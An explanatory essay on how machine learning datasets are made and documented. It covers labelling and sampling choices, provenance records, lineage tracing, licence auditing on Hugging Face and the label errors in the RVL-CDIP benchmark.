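# Machine learning datasets as processes: provenance, labelling choices and documentation

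## What it means to treat a dataset as a process

A machine learning dataset is a collection of examples, often with labels, that people use to train or test a model. Typical examples are photographs with the names of the objects they show, sentences with their translations, and medical scans with diagnoses. A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which a training program tunes until the formula's outputs come close to the answers in the examples. Most people who work with a dataset download it as a finished file. From about 2019, a group of researchers, many of them at Google, began to ask who makes these files, why and how. They argue that a dataset's contents result from a long series of decisions, and that someone who does not know those decisions often cannot tell what a model has learned from the dataset or what the model's score on it means.

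### A dataset of forum comments

Suppose a company runs a gardening forum whose moderators can no longer read everything. To build a model that sorts comments into abusive and acceptable, it collects 10,000 comments and pays people to mark each one. Each mark is a label, the answer attached to an example, and the person or model that assigns it is an annotator. The company puts 9,000 comments into a training set, which the model learns from, and holds back 1,000 as a test set for evaluating the finished model. Ciston (2025), in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, compares training data to a student's study guide and test data to the final exam. Developers often keep a separate portion, the validation data, as a practice test while they adjust the design. If the company publishes its test set with a scoring rule, such as the share of comments sorted correctly,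 so that others can compare their models on it, the test set becomes a benchmark, with its labels as the answer key.

The company has made decisions at every stage, starting with its motive. It wants to save moderators' time, so it looks for comments that plainly break the forum's rules. If it had wanted to stop newcomers from leaving, it would have collected the threads after which they left, and these would have included many comments that were polite but condescending.

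Sampling comes next. If two comments in a hundred are abusive, a random sample of 10,000 will hold about 200 abusive ones, which the company thinks is too few to learn from. So it takes half its comments from those that readers have reported. The file now has plenty of the kind of abuse that people report, but very little from threads where everyone joined in.

The label also depends on the available categories. If there are only two, annotators have to label "anyone who sprays that near a pond deserves to drown in it" as either abusive or acceptable. With a separate category for threats, or one for unclear cases, they would have labelled it differently.

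To label the data, the company shows each comment on its own to three annotators and uses the majority label. Two old friends trading insults about each other's roses look abusive this way, but they might not if the annotators could see the whole thread.

Cleaning can remove meaningful data, even though it seems the most harmless step. When the company deletes duplicates and anything under four words, it removes "Get lost" and thirty-nine of the forty copies of an insult that one member posted under another's photographs. Repeated posts like these are roughly what a harassment campaign looks like in the data.

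The company publishes the majority label for each comment but not the individual votes. Anyone who downloads the file can see that a comment counts as abusive, but not that one annotator in three disagreed. A second company then reuses the file for a forum of teenage video-game players, who use the same words differently. It could label 500 comments of its own to check how well the old labels carry over, but it doesn't.

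A year later, somebody notices that annotators had marked as abusive many comments that only quote an insult in order to complain about it. The first company can correct the labels under the old file name, publish a numbered second version or leave the labels unchanged. If it corrects them without announcing the change, researchers who downloaded the file before and after the correction will have different labels under the same file name.

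The voting rule alone illustrates how much one of these decisions can matter. Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 test comments get votes for abusive from all three annotators, 50 from two, 90 from one and 800 from none. Model A flags only the 60 comments that all three annotators voted abusive, while Model B flags all 200 that got at least one vote.

| Votes needed for the label "abusive" | Comments with that label | Model A correct | Model B correct |
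|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 60 | 100% | 86% |
| Two or more | 110 | 95% | 91% |
| One or more | 200 | 86% | 100% |

The comments, the annotators and the models stay the same throughout. The winner depends on a setting that the published file does not contain.

### The artefact view and the process view

One view of datasets, which might be called the artefact view, is that a dataset is a fixed file that stands for a task. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of research on datasets, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) borrow David Schlangen's distinction between two definitions of a task. The intensional definition describes in words how output should relate to input ("decide whether a comment is abusive"). The extensional definition is the set of input and output pairs in the dataset. Someone who holds the artefact view lets the pairs stand in for the description, and so treats doing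 well on the pairs as being good at spotting abuse.

Everyday usage encourages this, as the name "ImageNet" shows. ImageNet is a very large collection of labelled photographs and probably the best-known dataset in computer vision, the field that builds models to interpret images. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the name covers both a database, which had grown to about 32,000 categories by autumn 2011, and a much smaller benchmark derived from it for a competition. Practitioners who say "ImageNet" usually mean the data for the 2012 competition, whose categories are a rather skewed subset of the database's hierarchy. People also quite often use the name as shorthand for the general ability to recognise objects.

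On the process view, the meaning of the file depends on how people made it. Ciston points out that somebody has to generate data, and the means of doing so limit what the data can represent. An infrared camera, for example, records the heat of a face but not the colour of the eyes. Similarly, "11% of comments are abusive" is incomplete without "by majority vote of three people who saw each comment alone, in a sample weighted towards reported comments". This does not imply that labels are arbitrary or that one answer is as good as another, since most of the 800 comments that drew no votes really are harmless.

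*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020) divides dataset making into five stages modelled on software engineering. In requirements analysis, the makers decide what data they need and why. In design they decide how to get it, and in implementation they collect and label it. In testing they decide whether anyone should use the result, and maintenance covers what happens afterwards. The paper draws these stages as a cycle, since the makers may have to return to the requirements if they find a problem in testing. Requirements and design are easy to confuse. "The test set must include abuse that nobody reported" is a requirement, while "search the threads with the most moderator bans" is a design. A team that starts searching without setting the requirement cannot tell later whether the search worked.

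### Error, values and accountability

The case for studying how people make datasets consists of three claims that often appear together. The first is that errors stay hidden when people don't know how a dataset was made. The second is that the process builds values into the dataset. The third is that nobody can hold anyone to account without a record of the process. These claims rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one without the others.

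Paullada and colleagues give the fullest version of the claim about error. A model learns from the pairs in the file and is scored on them, however the task is described. Whether the pairs fit that description depends on how people gathered and labelled them. ImageNet's makers allowed one label per image, and crowdworkers (people paid small sums for small online tasks) largely determined it by saying whether a given object was visible. The label for a photograph with several objects may therefore name something in the background. Models can exploit such mismatches. Several teams trained language models on inputs missing an essential part, without which a person could do little better than guess, and the models still scored quite well, apparently by using accidental patterns in the wording. Because large datasets can't be inspected thoroughly, a user is unlikely to find such patterns by reading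 through the file. Paullada and colleagues therefore conclude that one needs to know how the file was made.

Paullada and colleagues' most telling evidence is a 2019 attempt by Recht and colleagues to rebuild ImageNet's test data. Recht's team followed the original published procedure and used images from the same period, yet the new dataset had different statistical properties. The differences came largely from how the team combined several annotators' answers into one label, and changing the required level of agreement produced vastly different datasets. This is close to an experiment, and it tests the equivalent of the forum's voting rule on a full-sized dataset. The results show that a dataset is sensitive to a threshold its users rarely think about. Paullada and colleagues also take them as a sign that the reference labels in datasets "do not correspond to truth", which seems too strong,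 since many of the labels can be correct at every threshold.

The claim about values rests on choices that no fact settles. For example, annotators could label a comment abusive because its author meant harm or because its target felt harmed, and they could apply either rule correctly. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) argue in *Bringing the People Back In* that datasets are full of such choices, which people later stop noticing. They compare datasets to infrastructure, such as pipes or roads, which people stop noticing once it works. After a dataset becomes established, researchers treat it as neutral and build on it, and a popular benchmark starts to determine which problems seem worth solving. The debates behind the dataset usually leave no archival record. They therefore argue that adding more examples of under-represented groups cannot fully fix an unfair dataset, since that leaves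 its categories and purpose unchanged.

Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton (2021), in *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, looked for the values of dataset makers in 114 publications on computer vision datasets. They found that authors favoured efficiency over care, universality over attention to context, impartiality over stating their own standpoint, and work on models over work on data. *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, a companion history of ImageNet by Hanna, Amironesei and Nicole (2021), finds similar assumptions: that more data is better, that meaning is something to construct by computation, and that some of the labour can stay invisible. Both studies rely on what dataset makers wrote. If authors boast of speed and never mention care, that is decent evidence of what they expected reviewers to reward but weaker evidence of how they worked, particularly as Hutchinson and colleagues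 suspect that authors cut details about data to make room for methods.

Jo and Gebru (2019) argue in *Lessons from Archives* that declining to choose what to collect is also a choice, a premise that the claims about error and values both need. They contrast machine learning's habit of gathering whatever is available, which they call laissez-faire, with the "interventionist" practice of archives, where trained staff judge each item against a mission statement that defines what to collect. They argue that two kinds of bias are present before collection starts. Historical bias is inequality in the world that data faithfully reproduces. Representational bias is the gap between the world and the part of it that people have digitised, and reweighting a sample cannot add material that the sample lacks.

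Jo and Gebru's worked case is WebText, the text collection on which OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2. OpenAI gathered about 8 million documents by following links from the discussion site Reddit, keeping a link if its post had at least three net upvotes. It also blocked some forums for sexually explicit or offensive content and removed Wikipedia. OpenAI used the upvote threshold as an easy proxy for quality, which left the selection to Reddit's voters. A 2013 survey had found that American users of the site were more likely than others to be male, urban and in their late teens or twenties. Jo and Gebru acknowledge that they inferred some of OpenAI's motives. They also don't measure how the rule affected GPT-2, so the case shows that a hands-off collection has a definite slant, but not how much the slant matters.

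Hutchinson and colleagues describe accountability as having three phases. Those responsible give information, a forum of interested people discusses it and asks for more, and then consequences follow. The discussion depends on information that is often missing for datasets, because many people handle the data, some of it comes from third parties, and nobody may know who labelled it. Digital traces can often show what somebody did, but rarely why. The makers should therefore write an account at each of the five stages, with a named owner for each. A datasheet, which answers set questions about a finished dataset, includes some of the same information.

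Hutchinson and colleagues call such records necessary but not sufficient for accountability. Denton and colleagues adopt an argument from Mulligan and others that showing people the inside of a system they have no power to change is a Pyrrhic victory. The forum member may learn which guideline led to the comment's removal and still have nobody to appeal to. The practical case for the five accounts also relies heavily on an analogy with software, where such documents are routine. Hutchinson and colleagues themselves ask for more empirical work on what data documentation costs and saves.

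Emily Denton and Alex Hanna co-wrote the survey, the accountability framework, the infrastructure paper and the study of vision datasets, so agreement among these works carries less weight than agreement among independent ones would.

### What 53 practitioners reported

Much of this argument comes from reading papers and inspecting files. For evidence from practitioners, its supporters usually cite *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021). Between May and July 2020, the Google team held interviews of about 75 minutes each with 53 people who build AI systems for uses where mistakes can hurt someone, such as cancer detection, landslide warning and lending. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 in or on the United States, and 14 in or on countries in East and West Africa, including ten for Nigeria.

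The team studied what it calls data cascades, "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues". In a data cascade, a small early fault in defining or collecting the data grows as other work comes to depend on it, and becomes apparent late. Of the 53 people interviewed, 49 (92%) reported at least one cascade, and 24 (45.3%) reported two or more in a given project, though the paper's findings section words the second figure more loosely, as two or more each.

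The most common kind of cascade, which 54.7% reported, arose when models were used in the physical world. Teams trained models on clean images, and then dust, a drop of oil or a camera that had shifted in the wind caused errors. Sambasivan (2021) notes in *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, a short summary of the study, that these cascades took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after the system was in use.

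Another 43.4% described problems caused by making decisions about data in a subject they did not know well. One team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. When patrollers disputed its predictions, the team found that most past attacks were missing from the data. Patrols that followed the model might have gone to the wrong places and left other areas unprotected.

Conflicting incentives came up in 32.1% of interviews. A community health worker said that recording data carefully had never changed their fixed monthly salary. A wildlife project needed a location every five minutes but often got one every hour, because people in the field had forgotten to reset an app. Poor documentation between organisations came up in 20.8% of interviews. One medical robotics project lost four months of data after collaborators changed the data's structure without understanding the context.

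The team recruited participants through developer communities, mailing lists, professional networks, personal contacts and referrals from other participants, and continued until new interviews stopped adding new themes. Interviewing people who are well placed to see problems is a sensible way to find out what kinds exist and how each develops, but it doesn't show how common they are. People who agree to talk for over an hour about data quality may well have had more than their share of problems with it, and the figure of 92% describes the 53 people in the study, not AI projects at large.

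The finer comparisons are even less reliable. Documentation cascades look almost three times as common in the African interviews as in the American ones, at 35.7% against 12.5%, but those percentages represent five people out of 14 and two out of 16. They also depend on how the researchers read each transcript, and the team did not calculate how often two readers agreed because it considered its codes a working tool, not a result. Many qualitative researchers would give the same reason, but it is a little inconsistent with reporting prevalence to one decimal place.

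Causes are even harder to establish. The practitioners traced failures back to early decisions about data, and in the poaching case their account is easy to believe. But the study has no matched group of projects that took more care, so the claim that cascades are often avoidable rests on a few teams that did avoid one. I put less weight on the percentages than on the delay that so many accounts describe. The damage from a decision about data can appear years later, when few people will think to look back at that decision.

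### Fixity, scale and completeness

Researchers who compare models have a good reason to prefer fixed files. An essay in the magazine Logic describes benchmarks as measurement devices that developers use to establish that one approach beats another. If every laboratory corrected its own copy of the forum test set, a two-point gap between models might come from the models or from the corrections, and nobody could tell which. Hutchinson and colleagues accept this, and add that a benchmark gains value as more people use it, because each new result can be compared with more others.

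A dataset can have both a fixed file and a known history. Treating it as a process means numbering its versions, recording how each came about, and naming the version when reporting a score. This would make datasets more fixed than they have generally been. Hutchinson and colleagues complained in 2020 that machine learning datasets lacked version control and permanent identifiers, and ImageNet has changed since its release. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) reports that ImageNet's makers have updated its categories for people after researchers found them highly problematic. Fixing the file also doesn't settle which model is better. In the forum example, all three answer keys are fixed, but they don't all give the same model the best score. Because that example is invented, it proves only that such a reversal can happen, and measurement is needed to find out how often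 rankings survive wrong labels in real benchmarks. The objection still identifies a real problem, since scores on a corrected version can't be compared with older scores until somebody runs the old models again, and some of those models will never be rerun.

Another objection is that one odd comment or one careless annotator hardly matters among millions of examples. This is right if the mistakes are independent of one another. If the true share of abusive comments is *p*, the share in a random sample of *n* comments will typically differ from it by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If *p* is 11%, the typical error is about one percentage point for 1,000 comments and about 0.03 of a point for a million.

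But the decisions that matter in the process view are not independent across examples. A voting rule applies to every comment. The three rules give 6%, 11% and 20% on the forum's figures, and a million comments with the same pattern of votes would give the same percentages, only more precisely. WebText's upvote threshold likewise shaped all 8 million documents. Adding data dilutes individual mistakes but not the effect of a shared rule, so as datasets grow, a larger share of their errors will tend to come from rules.

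In 2020, Paullada and colleagues hoped for smaller, more carefully made datasets and suspected that much of the progress at the time rested on shortcuts. Models trained on far larger collections have since become far more capable, which is strong evidence against any suggestion that loosely gathered data cannot produce real ability. It is much weaker evidence about test sets, which are often small enough to check by hand, and where errors in the answer key remain however good the model is. Jo and Gebru concede that full-time staff and careful records are expensive at large scale, and propose that institutions share the cost.

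Hutchinson and colleagues list several reasons to doubt that any record can be complete. People who commission a dataset may not say what they need, or may not want to commit themselves in writing. Some will bend the stated requirements to fit data they already have. Makers have blind spots, and nobody can foresee every later use. One could add that a long record may still mislead if its author wrote it afterwards to justify what had already happened.

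The process view does not require a complete record, however, only one that lets users answer the questions they actually have. A workable test for what to write down is whether a different decision would have produced a different file. By that test, the record should include the forum's voting rule but not the colour of the annotators' screens. Hutchinson and colleagues want a diary during collection as well as a report at the end, because writing at the time helps prevent self-justification.

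The test will still miss things. Two practitioners in the cascades study, who worked on aquaculture, had one chance to collect data in a remote Nordic sea and took ample field notes. When a fault turned up much later, they were able to diagnose it and save a large part of the dataset because they had noted the time of a lunch break, a detail that no list of important decisions would have included. The case is a reason to keep more notes than seem necessary, and it also suggests that even a careful record will lack some of what a later user needs.

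## Tracing where the data came from and on what terms

The field notes that saved the aquaculture dataset were a small provenance record. Provenance is the account of where data came from, who made or changed it, and on what terms. *PROV-DM*, a standard from the web standards body W3C, adds that people use this information to judge whether something is reliable.

A dataset's record should cover the original sources and the date of collection, the rule for choosing what to keep, each later change, the people responsible, the licence and, where the data concerns people, what they consented to. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, add decisions about the data, such as approving a source or waiving a restriction on it, and who made them. They want a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The record should also explain gaps.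 *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, calls for "exclusion provenance", an explanation of why some observations were never made or never became available. The gardening forum's record would note that the dataset has few comments from threads where everyone joined in the abuse, because nobody reported them.

### A worked record in PROV

W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) explains the three basic concepts that PROV uses to describe the history of a thing. An entity is a thing, such as a file, web page or model. An activity is a process that uses entities and generates new ones. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity.

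Suppose a company wants English questions and answers about gardening to train a model. It downloads a public web crawl, a bulk copy of pages that a program collected by following links. It keeps the German gardening pages, translates them, and has a language model rewrite them as questions with answers.

| Activity | Entities used | Entity generated | Agent | Plan followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
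| Crawling, March | Public websites | Crawl snapshot | Crawl operator | Crawler settings, including how to treat sites that opt out |
| Filtering, 2 June | Crawl snapshot | 40,000 German pages | Engineer A, for the company | Filter rule, version 3 |
| Translating, 9 June | German pages, translation model | 40,000 English pages | Engineer A, for the company | Translation settings |
| Rewriting, 20 June | English pages, language model | 100,000 questions with answers | Engineer B, for the company | Prompt, version 7 |

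In PROV's text notation, the filtering row becomes five statements:

```
used(ex:filter1, ex:crawl, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:germanPages, ex:filter1, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:germanPages, ex:crawl)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:filter1, ex:engineerA, ex:filterRule3)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:engineerA, ex:company)
```

The dashes stand for optional details, here the exact times. Each row's output is the next row's input, so a reader can trace any question back to the crawl.

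Provenance records are most useful when something goes wrong. Suppose an answer recommends a weedkiller that the original page warned against. The company can compare the answer with the English page, and the English page with the German one, to find out which step lost the warning. But it can do this only if it kept the intermediate files and labelled each question with the identifier of the page it came from. PROV can describe both whole files and single examples. If the company records provenance only for whole files, it can tell only that the answer came from one of 40,000 pages.

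PROV also treats every revision as a new entity, so the forum company that corrected its labels under the old file name would have to record two entities and a link between them. *SetGo* (Wilkinson, Shpilker and Brewer, 2026) describes a tool for scientific datasets that records a checksum for each file. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, so if someone replaces the file without saying so, the checksum will no longer match. The tool can also export its results in Croissant, a machine-readable format for dataset descriptions.

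SetGo also scores how complete a dataset's description is. In one demonstration, a climate dataset's score rose from 57% to 91% after the user entered an identifier, a licence and a source. Software can check that these fields are filled in and correctly formatted, but it cannot verify that the information is true.

PROV has no term for a licence or consent, but a record can attach both as attributes from another vocabulary, as W3C does in the primer with an article's title. In the gardening example, the licence and consent belong to the individual web pages, each with its own author and terms, so a single licence field on the finished question file can't hold them.

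### Rebuilding a lineage that nobody recorded

Few datasets come with a record like this. In *Tiny model, full provenance*, a post about a provenance project at the Apache Software Foundation, Nierbeck and Goodyear (2026) ask what data a typical language model learned from and under which licences, and write that the honest answer is "a shrug with a bibliography". Anyone who wants to know a dataset's lineage (the chain of datasets and transformations that produced it) has to reconstruct it from whatever the makers published.

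A team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has automated this work for post-training datasets, which developers use to teach a language model to follow instructions and solve problems after its first training on bulk text. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes the system, and *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) applies a revised version to more datasets. The system starts with a dataset on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and datasets, and confirms that it exists and when it was released. It then reads the dataset's description page and follows the links to papers, code and blog posts. Language models pick out the sources that the makers used, leaving out datasets mentioned only as tests or comparisons. For each source, they record how the makers used it, the supporting passage and a confidence level. The system then merges duplicates, matches informal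 names to Hugging Face identifiers and discards any source released later than the dataset supposedly built from it. It repeats these steps for each remaining source, stopping at datasets that name no sources or that predate 2020. Experts check the low-confidence links.

The result is a lineage graph, in which points represent datasets and arrows show inheritance between them. Li and colleagues started from 83 popular datasets and reached 430, connected by 971 links. The graph helped them find faults that are hard to see in any one dataset. In open-instruct-v1, 46% of the examples were exact repeats, because the same source had entered by more than one route.

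A more serious case involves Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Two training datasets, DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset and Big-Math-RL-Verified, include problems from it. A third, Caco-1.3M, was built on both and so indirectly took in 38% of Omni-MATH's problems. A model trained on Caco-1.3M may therefore score well on Omni-MATH partly because it has memorized problems, and readers could not tell this from the list of Caco-1.3M's immediate sources.

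The system's main weakness is that it relies on what people wrote about datasets. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot recover a source that the makers forgot or concealed, and in such cases outsiders may depend on laws that require disclosure. Language models also produce false links at times, and the paper's main text gives no error rate for the unchecked links. Some of the graph's statistics seem unstable too. Mathematics datasets had an average lineage depth of 5.18 in the first paper and 2.92 in the second, which started from a different selection. The individual cases are more convincing than the averages because anyone can confirm an overlap by comparing the files.

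When documentation doesn't show where a model's training data came from, the model itself may still hold traces of that data. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) divides long documents into chunks, checks each for signs that the model was trained on it, and combines the results into a score for the document or a whole collection. An investigator using such tests has to supply the suspected text. *idSCD* (2026), which presents another such method, cautions that the results are statistical evidence, not definitive proof.

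### Why a licence tag is not a licence

A licence is a permission from someone who holds the rights to a work, usually with conditions. A licence tag is a short entry on a dataset's web page that names the licence, such as "mit". The MIT licence allows almost any use, but it requires people who pass on copies to include the licence text and the copyright notice. If the page has only the tag, anyone sharing the dataset has no notice to include and may not know who gave the permission.

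The tag may also be wrong. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, describe "license laundering", in which somebody, typically not the rights holder, redistributes a work under an incorrect licence. A dataset's licence can also mislead because it may cover only the collection. Several large web datasets, including Dolma and FineWeb, carry the ODC-By licence, which does not cover the individual documents. Copyright in those documents stays with their authors.

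Kandpal and colleagues faced these problems when building the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. They accepted a source only if they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence information, so they rejected OpenAlex, a large index of scholarly work. They also rejected licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. To find web pages, they automatically searched 52 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public web crawl, for signs of a Creative Commons licence. Because this search also caught pages that merely credited a Creative Commons photograph, they checked the 1,000 web domains with the most text by hand and kept only those that licensed all their content. They also hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish original speech under an open licence.

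This is about as careful as licence checking gets at such a scale, but Kandpal and colleagues still warn that laundered works may have slipped through. Public-domain documents can also quote copyrighted books, and owners may have changed their licences since the team collected the text in late 2024. Despite the licence restrictions, two models trained on the data performed comparably to Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar computing budgets.

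For ready-made task datasets, the Common Pile team relied on the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits datasets by hand. The Initiative published a large audit of dataset licensing in 2024 and has since extended its work from text to speech and video. It found that many datasets had no explicit licence documentation, and that hosting sites often listed datasets under more permissive terms than their creators intended. A person who reads the original paper and licence can notice a mismatch that a program reading only tags would miss, but people can check only a limited number of datasets this way.

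### The audit of 124,278 supply chains

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, tried to check licences on a much larger scale. They traced chains from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application that uses the model. The datasets and models were on Hugging Face, and the applications were on the code-sharing site GitHub. They started with all 1,922,385 models listed on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025, kept those that at least one user had liked, and added the models they were derived from. They then looked up the training datasets listed on the models' pages and searched GitHub for Python programs that load the models. This gave 124,278 chains, with 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.

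In 28,724 of these chains, all three parts were tagged as MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause, which are common permissive licences. The team used a licence scanner to check each part for the full licence text and a copyright notice.

| Permissively tagged | Number | Licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
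| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets. Large organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent publishers, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, only seven had both items. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the websites shape these habits, since GitHub users expect a licence file while Hugging Face treats the licence mainly as an entry on the description page. Missed files are unlikely to explain the result. The team read only files whose names suggested a licence or a description, but when it scanned every file in 345 datasets, it found only five where this shortcut had missed the licences altogether.

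The team also checked whether copyright notices were preserved downstream. It took the few datasets and models that had both items and searched for their notices in what people had built from them. Of the 58 links from these datasets to models, 16 (27.59%) preserved the notice, as did 121 (5.75%) of the 2,104 links from these models to applications. When both the dataset and the model had proper notices, 12 of 27 applications kept both.

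The 27.59% figure is too uncertain to justify two decimal places. Even if the 58 links were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 18% to 40%. They are not, because only 23 datasets had both items, so some account for several links. The search also required an exact match apart from punctuation, spacing and capitals, so it missed any reworded notice.

The legal effect of a missing licence text is less clear. Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse without the text and notice may fall outside the licence, but they are not lawyers. Creators who tagged their own dataset "mit" presumably meant to permit reuse, and they can fix the omission by uploading the text. Uploading it does not help if the person who chose the tag never held the rights, which this audit did not check.

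Selection also limits the result. Only 136,890 of the 1.92 million models (7.1%) had a training dataset listed in the relevant field, and a model without one cannot be part of a chain. That percentage understates documentation among the models people use, since more than nine in ten models on the site had no likes. Among the liked models and their ancestors, the team could link 39,942 of 152,246 (26%) to a dataset. Still, the final chains contain about one in 290 of the models on the site. Developers who fill in the field may be more careful, in which case the remaining models are probably worse documented. But a company that has paid for its data may keep its sources private, and its properly licensed models would then be missing from the audit. The 96.5% figure is good evidence about popular, permissively tagged datasets on Hugging Face, but neither it nor the figures for notices represents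 AI development in general.

A follow-up, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), compared the licence tags along 232,270 chains of datasets, models and applications, and found that 62.3% included at least one component with no declared licence. A few famous datasets cause much of this. ImageNet-1K, the version of ImageNet that most people train on, declares no licence, yet 208 of the 243 models linked to it do. Share-alike licences, which require derived works to carry the same terms, were still in place at the application in only 4.7% of the chains that began with one, compared with 95.1% for permissive licences.

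The contrast between those two percentages is partly an artefact. If most developers choose permissive tags out of habit, the tag downstream of a permissive one will nearly always be permissive too, whether or not anyone checked. Share-alike terms do get lost, but courts have not settled whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it, so a lost tag is not necessarily a breach.

*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found licence conflicts in 52% of the chains it studied, but that figure depends on what counts as a conflict. The count includes missing licences and pairs such as MIT and Apache-2.0, which developers routinely combine. Wang, Chen and colleagues reported 60 conflicts to the projects concerned, and developers had confirmed 11 by the time of writing.

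### Data written by a model

In the last step of the gardening example, a language model may have added facts and phrases that were not in the 40,000 pages. The model's training data, most of which the company knows nothing about, is therefore also a source of the questions. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of provenance research, warns that such synthetic datasets can pass on the bias of the model that generated them and may contain proprietary text from its training data.

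PROV can represent the model, like the pages, as an entity that the rewriting step used. It also allows software to be an agent, but a record that lists the model as the only agent leaves out whoever chose the model and wrote the prompt. The record should give the model's exact version, the prompt, the settings, the date and the provider's terms of use. The exact version is needed because a provider may change the model it offers under the same name. If a second model discarded answers it classified as wrong, the record should include that model and its instructions.

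Kandpal and colleagues note that nobody has established whether people may put any licence they like on text from a model trained on unlicensed data, and they left such text out of the Common Pile. This was a cautious choice for a collection meant to have clear permissions. The same rule would exclude much current post-training data, which developers often produce by having a stronger model answer or rewrite existing questions. Rewriting also makes it more important to record where data came from, because a search for matching text won't connect two datasets that have the same origin but no sentences in common.

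### What a complete record leaves open

A complete and honest record establishes facts such as which pages the company used, when it copied them and what it did to them, but not whether the data is any good. The gardening advice may have been wrong on the original page, and every later step may have preserved the error. RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of scanned documents, has a well-known source and still contains many errors, some of which stem from that source.

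A provenance record can provide evidence about whether a dataset is legal to use, but it cannot settle the question. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated with an MIT licence tag although the rights holders had granted no licence. In a case against Anthropic, a US federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from this and similar cases that courts ask separately whether the training was permitted and whether the developer obtained the copy lawfully. Provenance bears directly on the second question but less on the first, on which courts have disagreed. Another US court rejected the fair use defence of a company that had trained a potentially competing product on a legal publisher's material.

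Consent is separate from licensing, because the person who can license a work may not be the person it describes. A photographer, for example, can license a portrait without asking the sitter. Even people who license their own work openly may not have had AI in mind, as Kandpal and colleagues concede about the Common Pile. Some website owners use signals to tell crawlers what they may collect, but *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) reports that technology firms have at times ignored these signals. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), which lists the data used for music systems, warns that a listing does not establish that using the data is legal or that its creators consented.

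A gardener may also change their mind and ask the company to remove a page. If the company has recorded where each example came from, it can find the page's translation and every question made from it, and delete them from the dataset. But a model already trained on those questions will keep what it learned until somebody retrains or alters it.

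## How the source of the RVL-CDIP benchmark shaped its errors

RVL-CDIP is the most widely used benchmark for document classification, the task of identifying a scanned page's type, such as invoice or letter. Adam Harley and two colleagues built it in 2015 from 400,000 page images, 25,000 in each of 16 categories, and reserved 40,000 for testing. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) report an audit of the whole benchmark, including a check of every label by hand. They attribute its main defects to the source of the pages, an archive that tobacco companies assembled for a lawsuit and that nobody curated for machine learning. This explanation fits some defects better than others.

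### From the lawsuit to the benchmark

The pages are mostly internal papers of US tobacco companies. They became public through the settlement of a lawsuit that US states brought in the 1990s, according to *Complex Document Information Processing (CDIP) dataset*, a catalogue entry from the US standards agency NIST. The library of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) says the companies gave 40 million pages to the National Association of Attorneys General, which passed them to the library.

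*Building a Test Collection for Complex Document Information Processing* (Lewis, Agam and colleagues, 2006) describes turning such papers into IIT-CDIP, a research collection for testing software that searches scanned documents. Untidy files suit that purpose because real archives are untidy. In *13 million documents and counting* (2011), the archive's manager described duplicates and wrong dates in the companies' files, and having to choose between loading a batch as it was and spending time on the worst faults. Harley's team took the pages for RVL-CDIP from IIT-CDIP and used the document types already recorded there as labels.

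### Labels without definitions

Harley's team chose the 16 categories partly because each had at least 25,000 documents in the collection. They warned of "missing or erroneous tags" but published no definitions of the categories. Nobody recorded who assigned the tags, though Larson and Leach think library staff did. A memo tagged "letter" matters little to someone searching for what an executive knew in 1975, but the benchmark scores models on whether they can tell memos from letters.

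To count the wrong labels, Larson and Leach first had to decide what each category meant. They read 1,000 training pages from each category and wrote criteria based on what they found. When two categories contained the same kind of page, they sometimes assigned it to the one where it was more common. Cheques made up 8.8% of the budget pages they read and 3.8% of the invoices, so they assigned cheques to the budget category. Seven undergraduate volunteers then compared all 400,000 pages with the criteria over about two years, and the project lead reviewed every label they rejected or doubted.

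A full review of the labels found about 10.5% of them to be wrong: 5.2% of pages fit none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belong in a different one, and 1.5% fit two or more, including the one they are in. The error rate was 1.5% for resumes, which are easy to recognise, and 31.3% for letters. About half of the mislabelled letters fit no category at all, and most of the others are memos. *On Evaluation of Document Classification with RVL-CDIP* (Larson, Lim and Leach, 2023) had estimated an error rate of 8.1% from a sample, without counting pages that fit several categories. On the same basis, the full review gives 9.0% for the training pages.

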